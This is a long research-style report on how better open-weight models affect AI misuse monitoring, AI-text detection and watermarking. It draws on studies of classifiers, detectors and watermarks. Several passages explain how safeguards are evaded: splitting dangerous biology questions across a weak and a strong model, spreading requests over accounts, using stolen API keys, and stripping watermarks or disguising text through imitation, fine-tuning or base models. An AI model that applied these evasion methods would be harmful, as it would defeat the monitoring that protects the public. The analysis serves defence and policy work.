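Bans work only if the offender can't return under another name. When OpenAI banned the accounts of a Cambodian scam operation, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Providers can ask for identity documents or a verified payment method, but offenders can get around these checks. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's tool switched between keys so that its requests blended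 in with the owners' own.

### Why linked requests reveal more

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker can split up a harmful task. It assumes the attacker has a weak open model without safeguards and access to a strong hosted model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task into innocent-looking questions, the strong one answers them, and the weak one combines the answers.

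The main test used 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, selected from thousands of candidates. Weak models usually got them wrong, and a Claude model with safeguards refused to answer them. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1% correctly because it refused almost all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised its score to 19%, and splitting the questions raised it to 51%. On several other models, jailbreaks matched or beat splitting.

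Brown and colleagues then tested how well classifiers could detect the split questions. They scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

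The researchers also tried judging users instead of single requests. Their system kept each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, and had a classifier read them together. This raised the trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B from 0.71 to 0.86.

Linking a user's requests helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose 20% of an offender's requests look suspicious, compared with 5% of an ordinary user's. A single suspicious request means little, but over 100 requests the offender will make about 20 suspicious ones and the ordinary user about five. The table uses these invented rates to show how well a provider could tell the two apart by counting suspicious requests, if each request were independent of the others.

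| Requests linked to one user | Suspicious requests needed for a flag | Offenders flagged | Ordinary users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 32% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 12 | 99% | 0.4% |

An offender who spreads 100 requests evenly over ten accounts moves from the last row to the middle one, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together. On average, about seven of the ten accounts would escape detection. Identity checks therefore make monitoring more accurate and bans harder to evade. Brown and colleagues add that switching accounts takes money and effort, and may itself look suspicious.

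An offender can also hide harmful requests among many harmless ones. This defeated a simpler system that looked only at a user's latest requests. A system that kept the user's most suspicious requests worked better, but enough harmless requests still caused many more false alarms with every classifier tested. These results come from simulated users, among whom offenders were much more common than among real customers.

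### What a stronger open model leaves to ask

Brown and colleagues define the attacker's gain from the guarded model, which they call misuse uplift, as a difference:

uplift = success with the guarded model's help − success with the open model alone

In the test, the open model alone did little better than guessing. If it could instead answer 45% of the questions unaided and 50% with help, the help would add only five percentage points, and many offenders wouldn't risk detection for so small a gain.

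Offenders who still use the guarded model will need it less often. If a project has 100 steps, and an early open model can do 20 of them and a later one 90, the offender's requests to the provider fall from 80 to 10. In the invented example above, that drop leaves the provider with too little evidence to catch most offenders, even with an unchanged detector. The remaining requests might be more revealing, though, because they concern the hardest steps.

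A more capable open model may also be better at disguising its queries. When Brown and colleagues improved how their weak model divided up questions, its success rate against OpenAI's o3 rose from 52% to 69%, even though it still lacked the knowledge to answer the questions itself.

Monitoring keeps some coverage even when open and closed models are equally capable, because hosted models remain useful to offenders. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider may run the same weights a hundred times faster than an attacker with poor hardware can. Hosted models may also come with better tools or private data, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one part of a task.

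In two of Anthropic's 2026 cases, offenders combined hosted and local models. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on the agency's own machines with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work on Claude but had no effect on the platform. In China, a military researcher used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model running on an internal network.

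The local models were probably open-weight. In both cases the provider could see the software being written but not how the customer used it. Neither case shows that a ban led anyone to adopt an open model, because both offenders were already using local models alongside Claude.

### Who can observe an open model

Using an open model leaves traces with other companies unless the user already has the weights and suitable hardware. An inference service, which runs open models and charges for their answers, can see as much as the developer of a closed model. A cloud company that rents out bare hardware normally sees much less.

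| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Inference service | Account, payment, requests and answers | The user's work on other models |
| Cloud company renting out hardware | Customer, payment, type of chip, hours of use | Requests and answers |
| Download platform | Model files, labels, number of downloads | Anything done after the download |

A hosting company's records can still help investigators. A Russian team that used Claude to write software for attack drones also rented a machine with graphics processors to train a model, so a hosting company had a record of the rental. But such a record looks much like that of any small business training a model, so it helps mainly when an investigator already has a name or an account to look for.

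Download platforms can inspect the files they distribute. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known platform for sharing open models. The scan found five that attacked the people who downloaded them, with 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but the rival platform Ollama still offered one of the files that day, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

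Hidden malware is relatively easy to detect because the evidence is in the file, but a model without refusals may contain nothing that distinguishes a criminal's copy from a researcher's.

### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the model's refusals. That total is about 0.2% of the repositories Düzgün counted, but it leaves out uncensored models that their uploaders did not label. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported in November that many of the tagged models were still available.

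Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it for that purpose. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other uncensored models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Models that other uploaders openly advertised for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

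The policy would be easier to defend if the platform applied it consistently to models advertised for attacks, though uploaders could then change the description without changing the model. A ban on every uncensored model would be harder to evade but also take tools away from security researchers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing such models to everyone is a different matter. Stricter moderation would therefore mostly hinder casual users.

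### The privacy cost of watching more

Monitoring more people means reading more private conversations, most of them innocent. Suppose a provider has a million users, 100 of them offenders, and uses the monitor in the last row of the invented example. The monitor would flag 99 offenders and more than 4,000 ordinary users. If investigators checked every flag, they would read the conversations of over 40 innocent people for each offender they found. A more accurate monitor would flag fewer ordinary users, but it would still have to process everybody's requests.

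The most informative monitoring also combines the most data about each person. To score the risk that offenders pose, Anthropic has combined their activity in its chat app, coding tool and programming interface with information from outside the company. Such records would be dangerous in the wrong hands, especially for dissidents in countries whose security services already use AI to track them.

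Identity checks carry a similar risk. One criminal group in Anthropic's report sent victims to fake verification pages that passed the victims' details to the real service. The victims completed a genuine identity check while the group captured their documents and took over the verified session. The group also used automated tools to get fraudulent accounts through identity checks.

Wider monitoring may drive people away from hosted models. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists data privacy, lower costs and greater control among the reasons organisations already adopt open models. A hospital that doesn't want a cloud company reading its patients' records has a good reason to run a model itself. If cloud companies inspected everything their customers computed, they would lose some of those customers, and with them the limited information they now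 have about what those customers do.

Checking the identity of people who rent large amounts of hardware, or who want access to especially dangerous capabilities, seems a better tradeoff because it affects fewer people and doesn't require anyone to read their requests.

### Accuracy and coverage

Monitoring can keep getting more accurate as models improve, because a provider can use its newest model as the monitor. In Brown and colleagues' test, the larger model gained five times as much as the smaller one from seeing a user's requests together. The main limit is that offenders with strong open models will send the provider fewer requests.

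Providers' coverage of misuse falls as open models become good enough for more kinds of it, but nobody has measured how quickly. In June, *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, reported that hackers were boycotting the leading hosted models en masse. But in August, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed logs that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers, and those attackers were still using hosted services, including Claude Code and Gemini.

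The logs show that the move to open models is incomplete, but not how far it has gone, because Talos studied computers running applications of this kind. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, providers' reports will increasingly cover less careful offenders. A fall in bans could then mean either that monitoring deters misuse or that misuse has moved to where providers can't see it. Evidence from attackers' own machines, collected regardless of which model they use, would help distinguish the two.

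## Does AI-generated content become harder to detect?

AI-written text has not become steadily harder to detect, at least when people use a model as its developer released it. A detector trained on a model's writing catches almost all of it, but can miss most of a new model's writing until the detector is retrained. Open-weight models weaken detection more when users alter them, because leading detectors classify some of the resulting text as human writing.

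A detector examines only the finished text, so it works without help from whoever made or ran the model. Its coverage is the share of AI-written text that a teacher, editor or website checks with it. Better open models don't directly reduce coverage, but they can cause the detector to miss more of the AI-written text it checks.

### A limit on every detector

The theoretical argument that detection will get harder starts from the idea that better models write more like people. Suppose human and AI texts come from two sources, each with its own probability of producing any given text. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0 if all the probabilities match and 1 if no text could come from both. When texts from the two sources are equally common, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, a standard result that Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* If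 TV is 0.2, that probability is 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a related limit on AUROC, the score that Brown and colleagues used for their misuse classifiers. Here, AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one.

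AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

The formula follows from a simpler one, which Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) set out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*:

share of AI text caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the average share of AI-written text that a detector catches over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the simpler limit, with the share caught capped at 100%, gives the AUROC formula. The simpler limit is more useful in practice. For example, if TV is 0.2 and a school accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI-written essays. To catch 90%, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

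Under either formula, detection gets worse only if the distance between AI and human text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-2 models, whose estimated distance from human web text fell with each increase in size. But to make the calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which ignores most of what a detector could use. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict human-written text, whereas today's chatbots are trained further as assistants, which can move their style away from ordinary human writing.

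### Why more text helps

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that the limit of 0.68 applies to a single text. Someone who suspects a social media account is automated can examine hundreds of its posts. If human and AI writing differ at all, the distance between collections of each approaches 1 as the collections grow.

Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance between the AI and human distributions is then 0.2 for a single post. A detector that counts the phrase across many independent posts is much more accurate than one that sees only a single post.

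| Posts from one account | Distance | Best possible accuracy | Limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 75% | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 85% | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 98% | 0.999 |

Better models would make AI-generated text harder to detect, but not impossible. The number of posts a detector needs is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of single human and AI posts. If that distance fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the detector would need about four times as many posts for the same accuracy.

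The argument applies better to automated accounts and large propaganda campaigns than to student essays. It assumes that the whole collection comes from one source, but a student may write one paragraph and have a chatbot write the next. A teacher also can't ask a student for a hundred more essays to test. Schnell adds that a longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but may not make it better.

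### Text from models as released

The best detectors make few mistakes on ordinary AI output. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on a counterpart to each written by models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. On medium and long passages, the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. A summary by the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth, gives higher miss rates of 2% to 4% for Pangram and 10% to 40% for a rival, Originality.ai.

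Epoch AI ran a similar test in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote passages of about 500 words in response to short requests. Pangram missed none of the 297 passages, Originality.ai missed one, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed two. These models are much more capable than those of 2025, but their ordinary writing was no harder to detect.

False positives used to be a serious problem. Schnell describes a 2023 study that tested seven detectors on 91 essays non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, that average fell to 11.6%. Several early detectors relied on predictable wording to identify AI text, but people writing in a second language often choose predictable words too.

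The best current detectors do much better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts written by people, including essays by learners of English, and it flagged none as AI-generated. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, so an independent replication would be useful.

Freely available detectors perform worse. Jabarian and Imas tested an older open detector that wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human-written passages as AI-generated, depending on the genre.

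### When a new model comes out

A detector that works very well on every model it was trained on can still fail on the next one. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured this with 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each abstract. The versions date from June 2023 to August 2026. They then trained detectors on rewrites from different versions and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

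| What the detector trained on | Share of AI rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The version it judges | 99.9% (median) |
| That version and the same company's earlier ones | 99.3% (median) |
| Only the company's earlier versions, in 18 of 20 cases | 95.4% (median) |
| Only earlier versions, judging GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Only earlier versions, judging Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only, judging OpenAI's versions from GPT-5 on | 0.6% at most |

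Most new versions caused detectors little trouble. The sharpest fall in detection came with Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4, the previous release, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%, so the model's writing was still easy to tell from human writing. The old detectors failed because they had learned to recognise a different style, not because of the theoretical limit.

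Changes in vocabulary explain the fall better than open weights do. Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are also open, yet detectors trained on their predecessors worked well on both, and the other collapse occurred with GPT-5, which is closed. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word and found that detectors transferred worse between versions whose vocabularies differed more (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed more from their predecessors than any other version did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that anyone deciding whether to trust an existing detector on a new model could first compare the model's vocabulary with that of older ones.

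The researchers also sent 400 rewrites from each version to Pangram. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. That share showed no significant trend by release date, which suggests that AI text is not becoming steadily harder to detect as models improve.

Pangram missed the GPT-5 version least, although GPT-5 had defeated detectors trained on its predecessors. This is probably because Pangram's developer had had a year to train on GPT-5's writing, while Muse-Glimmer had only come out in August 2026. Pangram had a similar lapse with another closed model, GPT-5.4. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram after that model's release and found that it recognised AI involvement in only 34% of the model's texts, although it was nearly perfect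 on older models.

On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. Its successor, Pangram 4.1, caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts in tests by Desai and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because those texts contained a model's ideas as well as its wording, whereas the rewritten abstracts kept human scientists' ideas.

### Covering old models as well as new ones

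Detectors need retraining on older models as well as the newest, because people still use the older ones. The three detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on OpenAI's latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nobody can withdraw an openly released model, so each release with a new style permanently adds to what detectors have to recognise.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 versions. First, they ran 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites, but together the detectors wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. They also trained a single detector on a mixture of rewrites from all the versions. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included some rewrites from Muse-Glimmer.

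How much false positives matter depends on how common AI text is. The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 abstracts and assumes, for illustration, that 100 of them are AI rewrites from a typical version.

| Screen | AI rewrites flagged | Human abstracts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors side by side | 99 | 1,178 | 8% |
| One detector for all versions | 97 | 79 | 55% |

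If half the abstracts were AI rewrites, 89% of the first screen's flags would be correct, with the same detectors and error rates. To judge how far to trust a flag, a journal therefore needs to estimate what share of its submissions are AI-written.

Setting a common threshold for the 23 detectors was a partial remedy. It reduced false positives to about the single detector's level, and the median share caught was still 99.3%. But the 23 detectors missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The single detector missed 37.9% of them, even after training on all the available rewrites.

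Human writing changes as well. Ren and colleagues trained a published method for estimating the amount of AI text on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, when almost none can have been AI-written. Its estimate was that AI had produced 15.1% of the sentences. Newer training data would help, but recent text that is certain to be human-written has become hard to find. A developer may have to pay writers and make sure they don't use a chatbot.

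### Better models as detectors

General-purpose models have become good detectors of AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same simple instructions and asked each to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and which had supplied its ideas. For the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, the share of texts on which a model got both answers right correlated strongly with its score (r = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship).

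The correlation describes how well models detect AI text, not how easily detectors recognise the models' own writing. It still matters for protection because each new generation gives defenders a better detector. When models judged the wording alone, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, another strong detector, compared with $376 with Pangram at its standard price.

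Defenders who rely on open models get less of this benefit. The most accurate open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83% accuracy. Another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 2.15% of human texts in a larger sample, compared with 0.01% for the closed Gemini 4 Carbon. A newspaper that can't send confidential documents to an outside company would therefore have to accept more false accusations or miss more AI text.

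General-purpose models may also cope better with new releases than specialised detectors do. On 200 stories that people or models wrote after the detecting models had finished training, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. However, only a test on a model as unusual as Muse-Glimmer would show whether general-purpose models avoid the collapses that Nakajima and Mizuno found.

### Tracing a text to its developer

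Investigators may also want to know which company's model wrote a text, since that company may have logs of the request. Desai and colleagues had five models guess the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight companies.

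Those eight include the best-known Chinese developers of open models, though not all of their models are open. The three best detecting models mistook at least 89% of the texts by the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude's. Earlier Kimi models were much easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6.

Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the cause, because it can pass on a model's style as well as its abilities. Anthropic has accused the developers of Kimi and GLM of distilling Claude. Whatever the cause, an investigator who relied on style could ask Anthropic for records it doesn't have, because the conversation took place on someone's own computer.

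### When users try to avoid detection

Detectors do much worse on text that someone has tried to disguise. Epoch AI asked the same three models to imitate the styles of 99 well-known writers. The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector missed.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitated fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blog posts | 4% | 6% | 19% |
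| Imitated scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| All imitations | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the overall miss rate to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero. The detectors still caught most of the imitations. All three models were closed, so this kind of evasion doesn't depend on open weights.

Someone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it to make its output harder to detect. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned models to match a particular author's style, after which Pangram detected only 3% of the output. If the model were open, no provider would see the fine-tuning.

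The form in which some developers publish their models can also affect how easily the output is detected. A base model has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B continue human-written passages from their opening sentences. The table shows the average probability the detectors assigned to the text having a human author.

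| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| After assistant training | 30.3% | 17.1% |

Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a Qwen model and with AI-written openings. They conclude that current detectors mostly recognise the effects of assistant training rather than anything common to all machine-written text. This would explain why ordinary chatbot output has stayed easy to detect as models have improved. It also means that detection depends on a style that open-model users can avoid by using the base model, which a company offering only a finished chatbot does not release.

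A base model is of limited use for deception because it continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so its output may wander from what the user wanted. The test also used a small model from 2024, and detector developers can add base-model text to their training data. That might be harder than retraining on a new chatbot's output, though, since base models are trained to imitate human writing as closely as possible. The argument of Sadasivan and colleagues is strongest here, because a better base model should produce text closer to human writing.

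Commercial tools for disguising AI text have had mixed success. In 2025 tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram withstood one called StealthGPT, but GPTZero and Originality.ai did not do as well. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular public audits. Detectors stay fixed between updates, which gives evaders an advantage because they can keep revising a text until it passes. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27% when Ren and colleagues produced AI text specifically to evade it.

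They also tested a defence that judges many texts together. It looks for features shared by a batch of texts and adjusts the detector to them, without labels showing which texts are AI-written. It correctly identified the disguised text as AI-written 93.3% of the time. This puts the idea of Chakraborty and colleagues into practice, because a thousand disguised texts from the same tool share a pattern that a single one may not reveal. A conference with thousands of submissions could use this defence. It would help much less against one person with a privately altered model, whose few texts may resemble nobody else's.

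### Images, voices and video

The theoretical limits hold for any two kinds of data, so they apply to images and recordings as well as text. A photograph or a minute of speech contains far more data than a paragraph, so a detector has more places to find traces of the generator. But websites and phone networks compress images and sound, which can destroy faint traces.

Detection accuracy is likely to differ across the three situations for these media too. A detector may do well on the standard output of generators it was trained on, less well on new generators, and worst against someone who alters an open generator to evade it. The experiments with text can't show how much accuracy would fall for a cloned voice or a faked video. A bank choosing a detector for voice fraud should therefore ask how it performed on generators released after its training, and at what false positive rate.

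## Do watermarks and provenance records survive open generators?

Watermarks work well on hosted models, but people who run open models usually get text or images without them. Researchers can build a watermark into a model's weights, where it survives compression but fades when users fine-tune the model. Signed provenance records for genuine photographs hold up much better, because forging a signature takes a secret key, which a better image generator doesn't supply. These records help only if many cameras and publishers add them and websites keep them attached.

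### How a text watermark works

Style-based detectors rely on differences that happen to exist between human and AI writing, while a watermark adds one deliberately. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many later watermarks build on.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The watermark changes this step as follows:

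1. The software computes a number from the previous token, using a formula that the provider can keep secret.
2. It uses this number to pick a random "favoured" set of tokens, which makes up a share γ of the vocabulary.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every favoured token.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

If the favoured tokens have a combined 50% chance, a bonus of 2 raises it to 88%. But a token outside the set that had a 99% chance still has at least a 93% chance. The watermark therefore mostly affects the choice of word where several words would fit, and it rarely prevents "Obama" from following "Barack".

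Checking a text doesn't require the model. Anyone with the formula can work out the favoured set at each position and count how many tokens fall in it. Someone who writes without the formula will hit the set about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and g is the number of those in the favoured set. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5 and 130 tokens are favoured. By chance, 100 would be favoured on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The text has 30 more than that, so z is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

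The formula slightly understates false positives at this length, as *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. It gives unmarked text about a 1 in 90,000 chance of reaching 130 favoured tokens. An exact calculation gives 1 in 75,000, a difference that hardly matters here.

In one test of 200-token texts with these settings, watermarked texts averaged 159.5 favoured tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts. Longer texts are easier to detect because, for a given share of favoured tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. If editing lowers that share from 65% to 55%, a text must be nine times as long to reach the same z.

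Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced a watermark for future Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It replaces the ordinary random numbers used to choose each word with numbers derived from a secret key and the preceding words. This doesn't favor any word, and the choices still look random to anyone without the key. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a full rewrite will. The mark is sparse in computer code and factual passages because they leave little choice of words. It also can't show whether Claude wrote a text or only edited it heavily.

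Each company has its own key, so a teacher would need a separate test for every provider. Running many tests adds fewer false positives with watermarks than it did with style detectors. If 20 watermark tests each had a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, together they would wrongly flag about 0.06% of human texts. The 23 style detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno ran side by side flagged 11.9%. A watermark's false positive rate also doesn't rise when models learn to write more like people.

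### Why the mark disappears on a private machine

The software that chooses the words adds these watermarks, and it is separate from the model's weights. A hosted model's provider runs that software and sends the user only the finished text. Someone who downloads a model runs their own software, which normally adds no watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that as open models approach closed ones in capability, malicious users can avoid watermarks by switching to an open model.

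As open models improve, watermarks added by hosted services could lose coverage, mainly in uses where only the best models are convincing. Better open models will change little for fake reviews and spam, because open models have probably been good enough for those for years.

### Building the mark into the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can try to make the model watermark its text no matter what software the user runs. One method trains the model to imitate the word choices of a watermarked copy of itself. Another, GaussMark, adds small random changes to some of the weights, and its detector checks whether a text fits those changes.

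Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether such marks survive what users commonly do to open models. Users often compress models, fine-tune them, or merge two by combining their weights, which can join the skills of both. The table shows the share of texts from Llama-2-7B in which the detector found the mark, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the model | Imitation training | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
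| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter | 98% | 97% |
| Removal of half the weights | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compression methods try to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on unmarked text teaches the model to write like that text, without the watermark. After a lighter kind of fine-tuning, which makes more limited changes to the weights, detection was still 96% or more with the mathematics training but only 52% with web text and the imitation method. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so small differences in the table mean little.

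People can make any of these changes without meaning to remove a watermark. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). A user who merges models may erase a watermark without knowing it was there. Scharff and colleagues trained a watermark to survive merging. At every training step, they blended the model with its unmarked original and adjusted the weights so the blend would still produce watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51.

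Fine-tuning still cut detection, at a false positive rate of 1%, from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned copies of the watermarked model recovered part of the loss, since both came from the same watermarked weights. A newer watermark, *OpenStamp* (2026), held up better than three rivals when its developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text, but all four weakened.

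Training a model on watermarked data for longer helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained one small GPT-2 model on about 40 million tokens of watermarked predictions and another on about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught 66% of texts from the first model and 91% from the second. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, it caught 73% and 84%. Training a large model this way would be expensive, and nobody knows whether it would have the same benefit.

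Watermarks built into a model's weights could still be useful when people use the model as released, since most of them aren't trying to hide anything. They do little against someone who wants unmarked text, because that person can choose one of the many capable open models that never had a watermark.

### When an open model redraws a picture

Some image watermarks alter the pixels of a finished picture, while others shape the picture as the generator makes it. The best of them withstand common edits. *SynthID-Image* (2025) tested a version of Google's image watermark against changes such as altered colours and added noise. With the most damaging settings, the detector found the mark in more than 99% of images overall, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and in more than 98% of images after several changes at once.

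Regeneration, in which an image model redraws the whole picture as a close copy with different fine detail, is a harsher test. In tests reported in *BiSLW* (2026), it severely degraded marks in the pixels and moderately degraded marks made by the generator. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) found that detection of generator-made marks fell steadily as regeneration became stronger. Both results are for watermarks other than SynthID, so they don't show how SynthID would fare.

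How well a watermark survives also depends on the generator. *CLaW* (2026) tested watermarks on images from two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Several that survived regeneration well with Stable Diffusion degraded substantially with FLUX, so a good result on one generator is weak evidence about another. Each of the three papers also introduces its own watermark that outlasted rivals, and defences often look strongest when their developers test them, as TAR did.

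*WaTeRFlow* (2025), which studied watermarks in images that a model turns into video, found that regenerating an image strongly enough to suppress its watermark also badly damaged the picture. This protects the watermark only as long as image models can't redraw a picture well, and better open models will probably reduce the damage.

### The proof that strong watermarks are impossible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output much worse.

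If a watermark detector rarely flags unmarked content, almost all the good answers to a request must lack the watermark. An attacker therefore only has to get from the marked answer to an unmarked one that is just as good. The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether an output is still good and can vary it with a reasonable chance of keeping it good. The attacker doesn't need the secret key.

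Whether the assumptions hold in practice depends on the available models, and a watermark may survive today because those models are bad at judging or varying content. But capable open models are useful for both tasks, and Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also removed several existing text and image watermarks with only minor loss of quality. Better open models thus weaken watermarks both by producing unmarked content and by making it easier to remove the marks that hosted models add.

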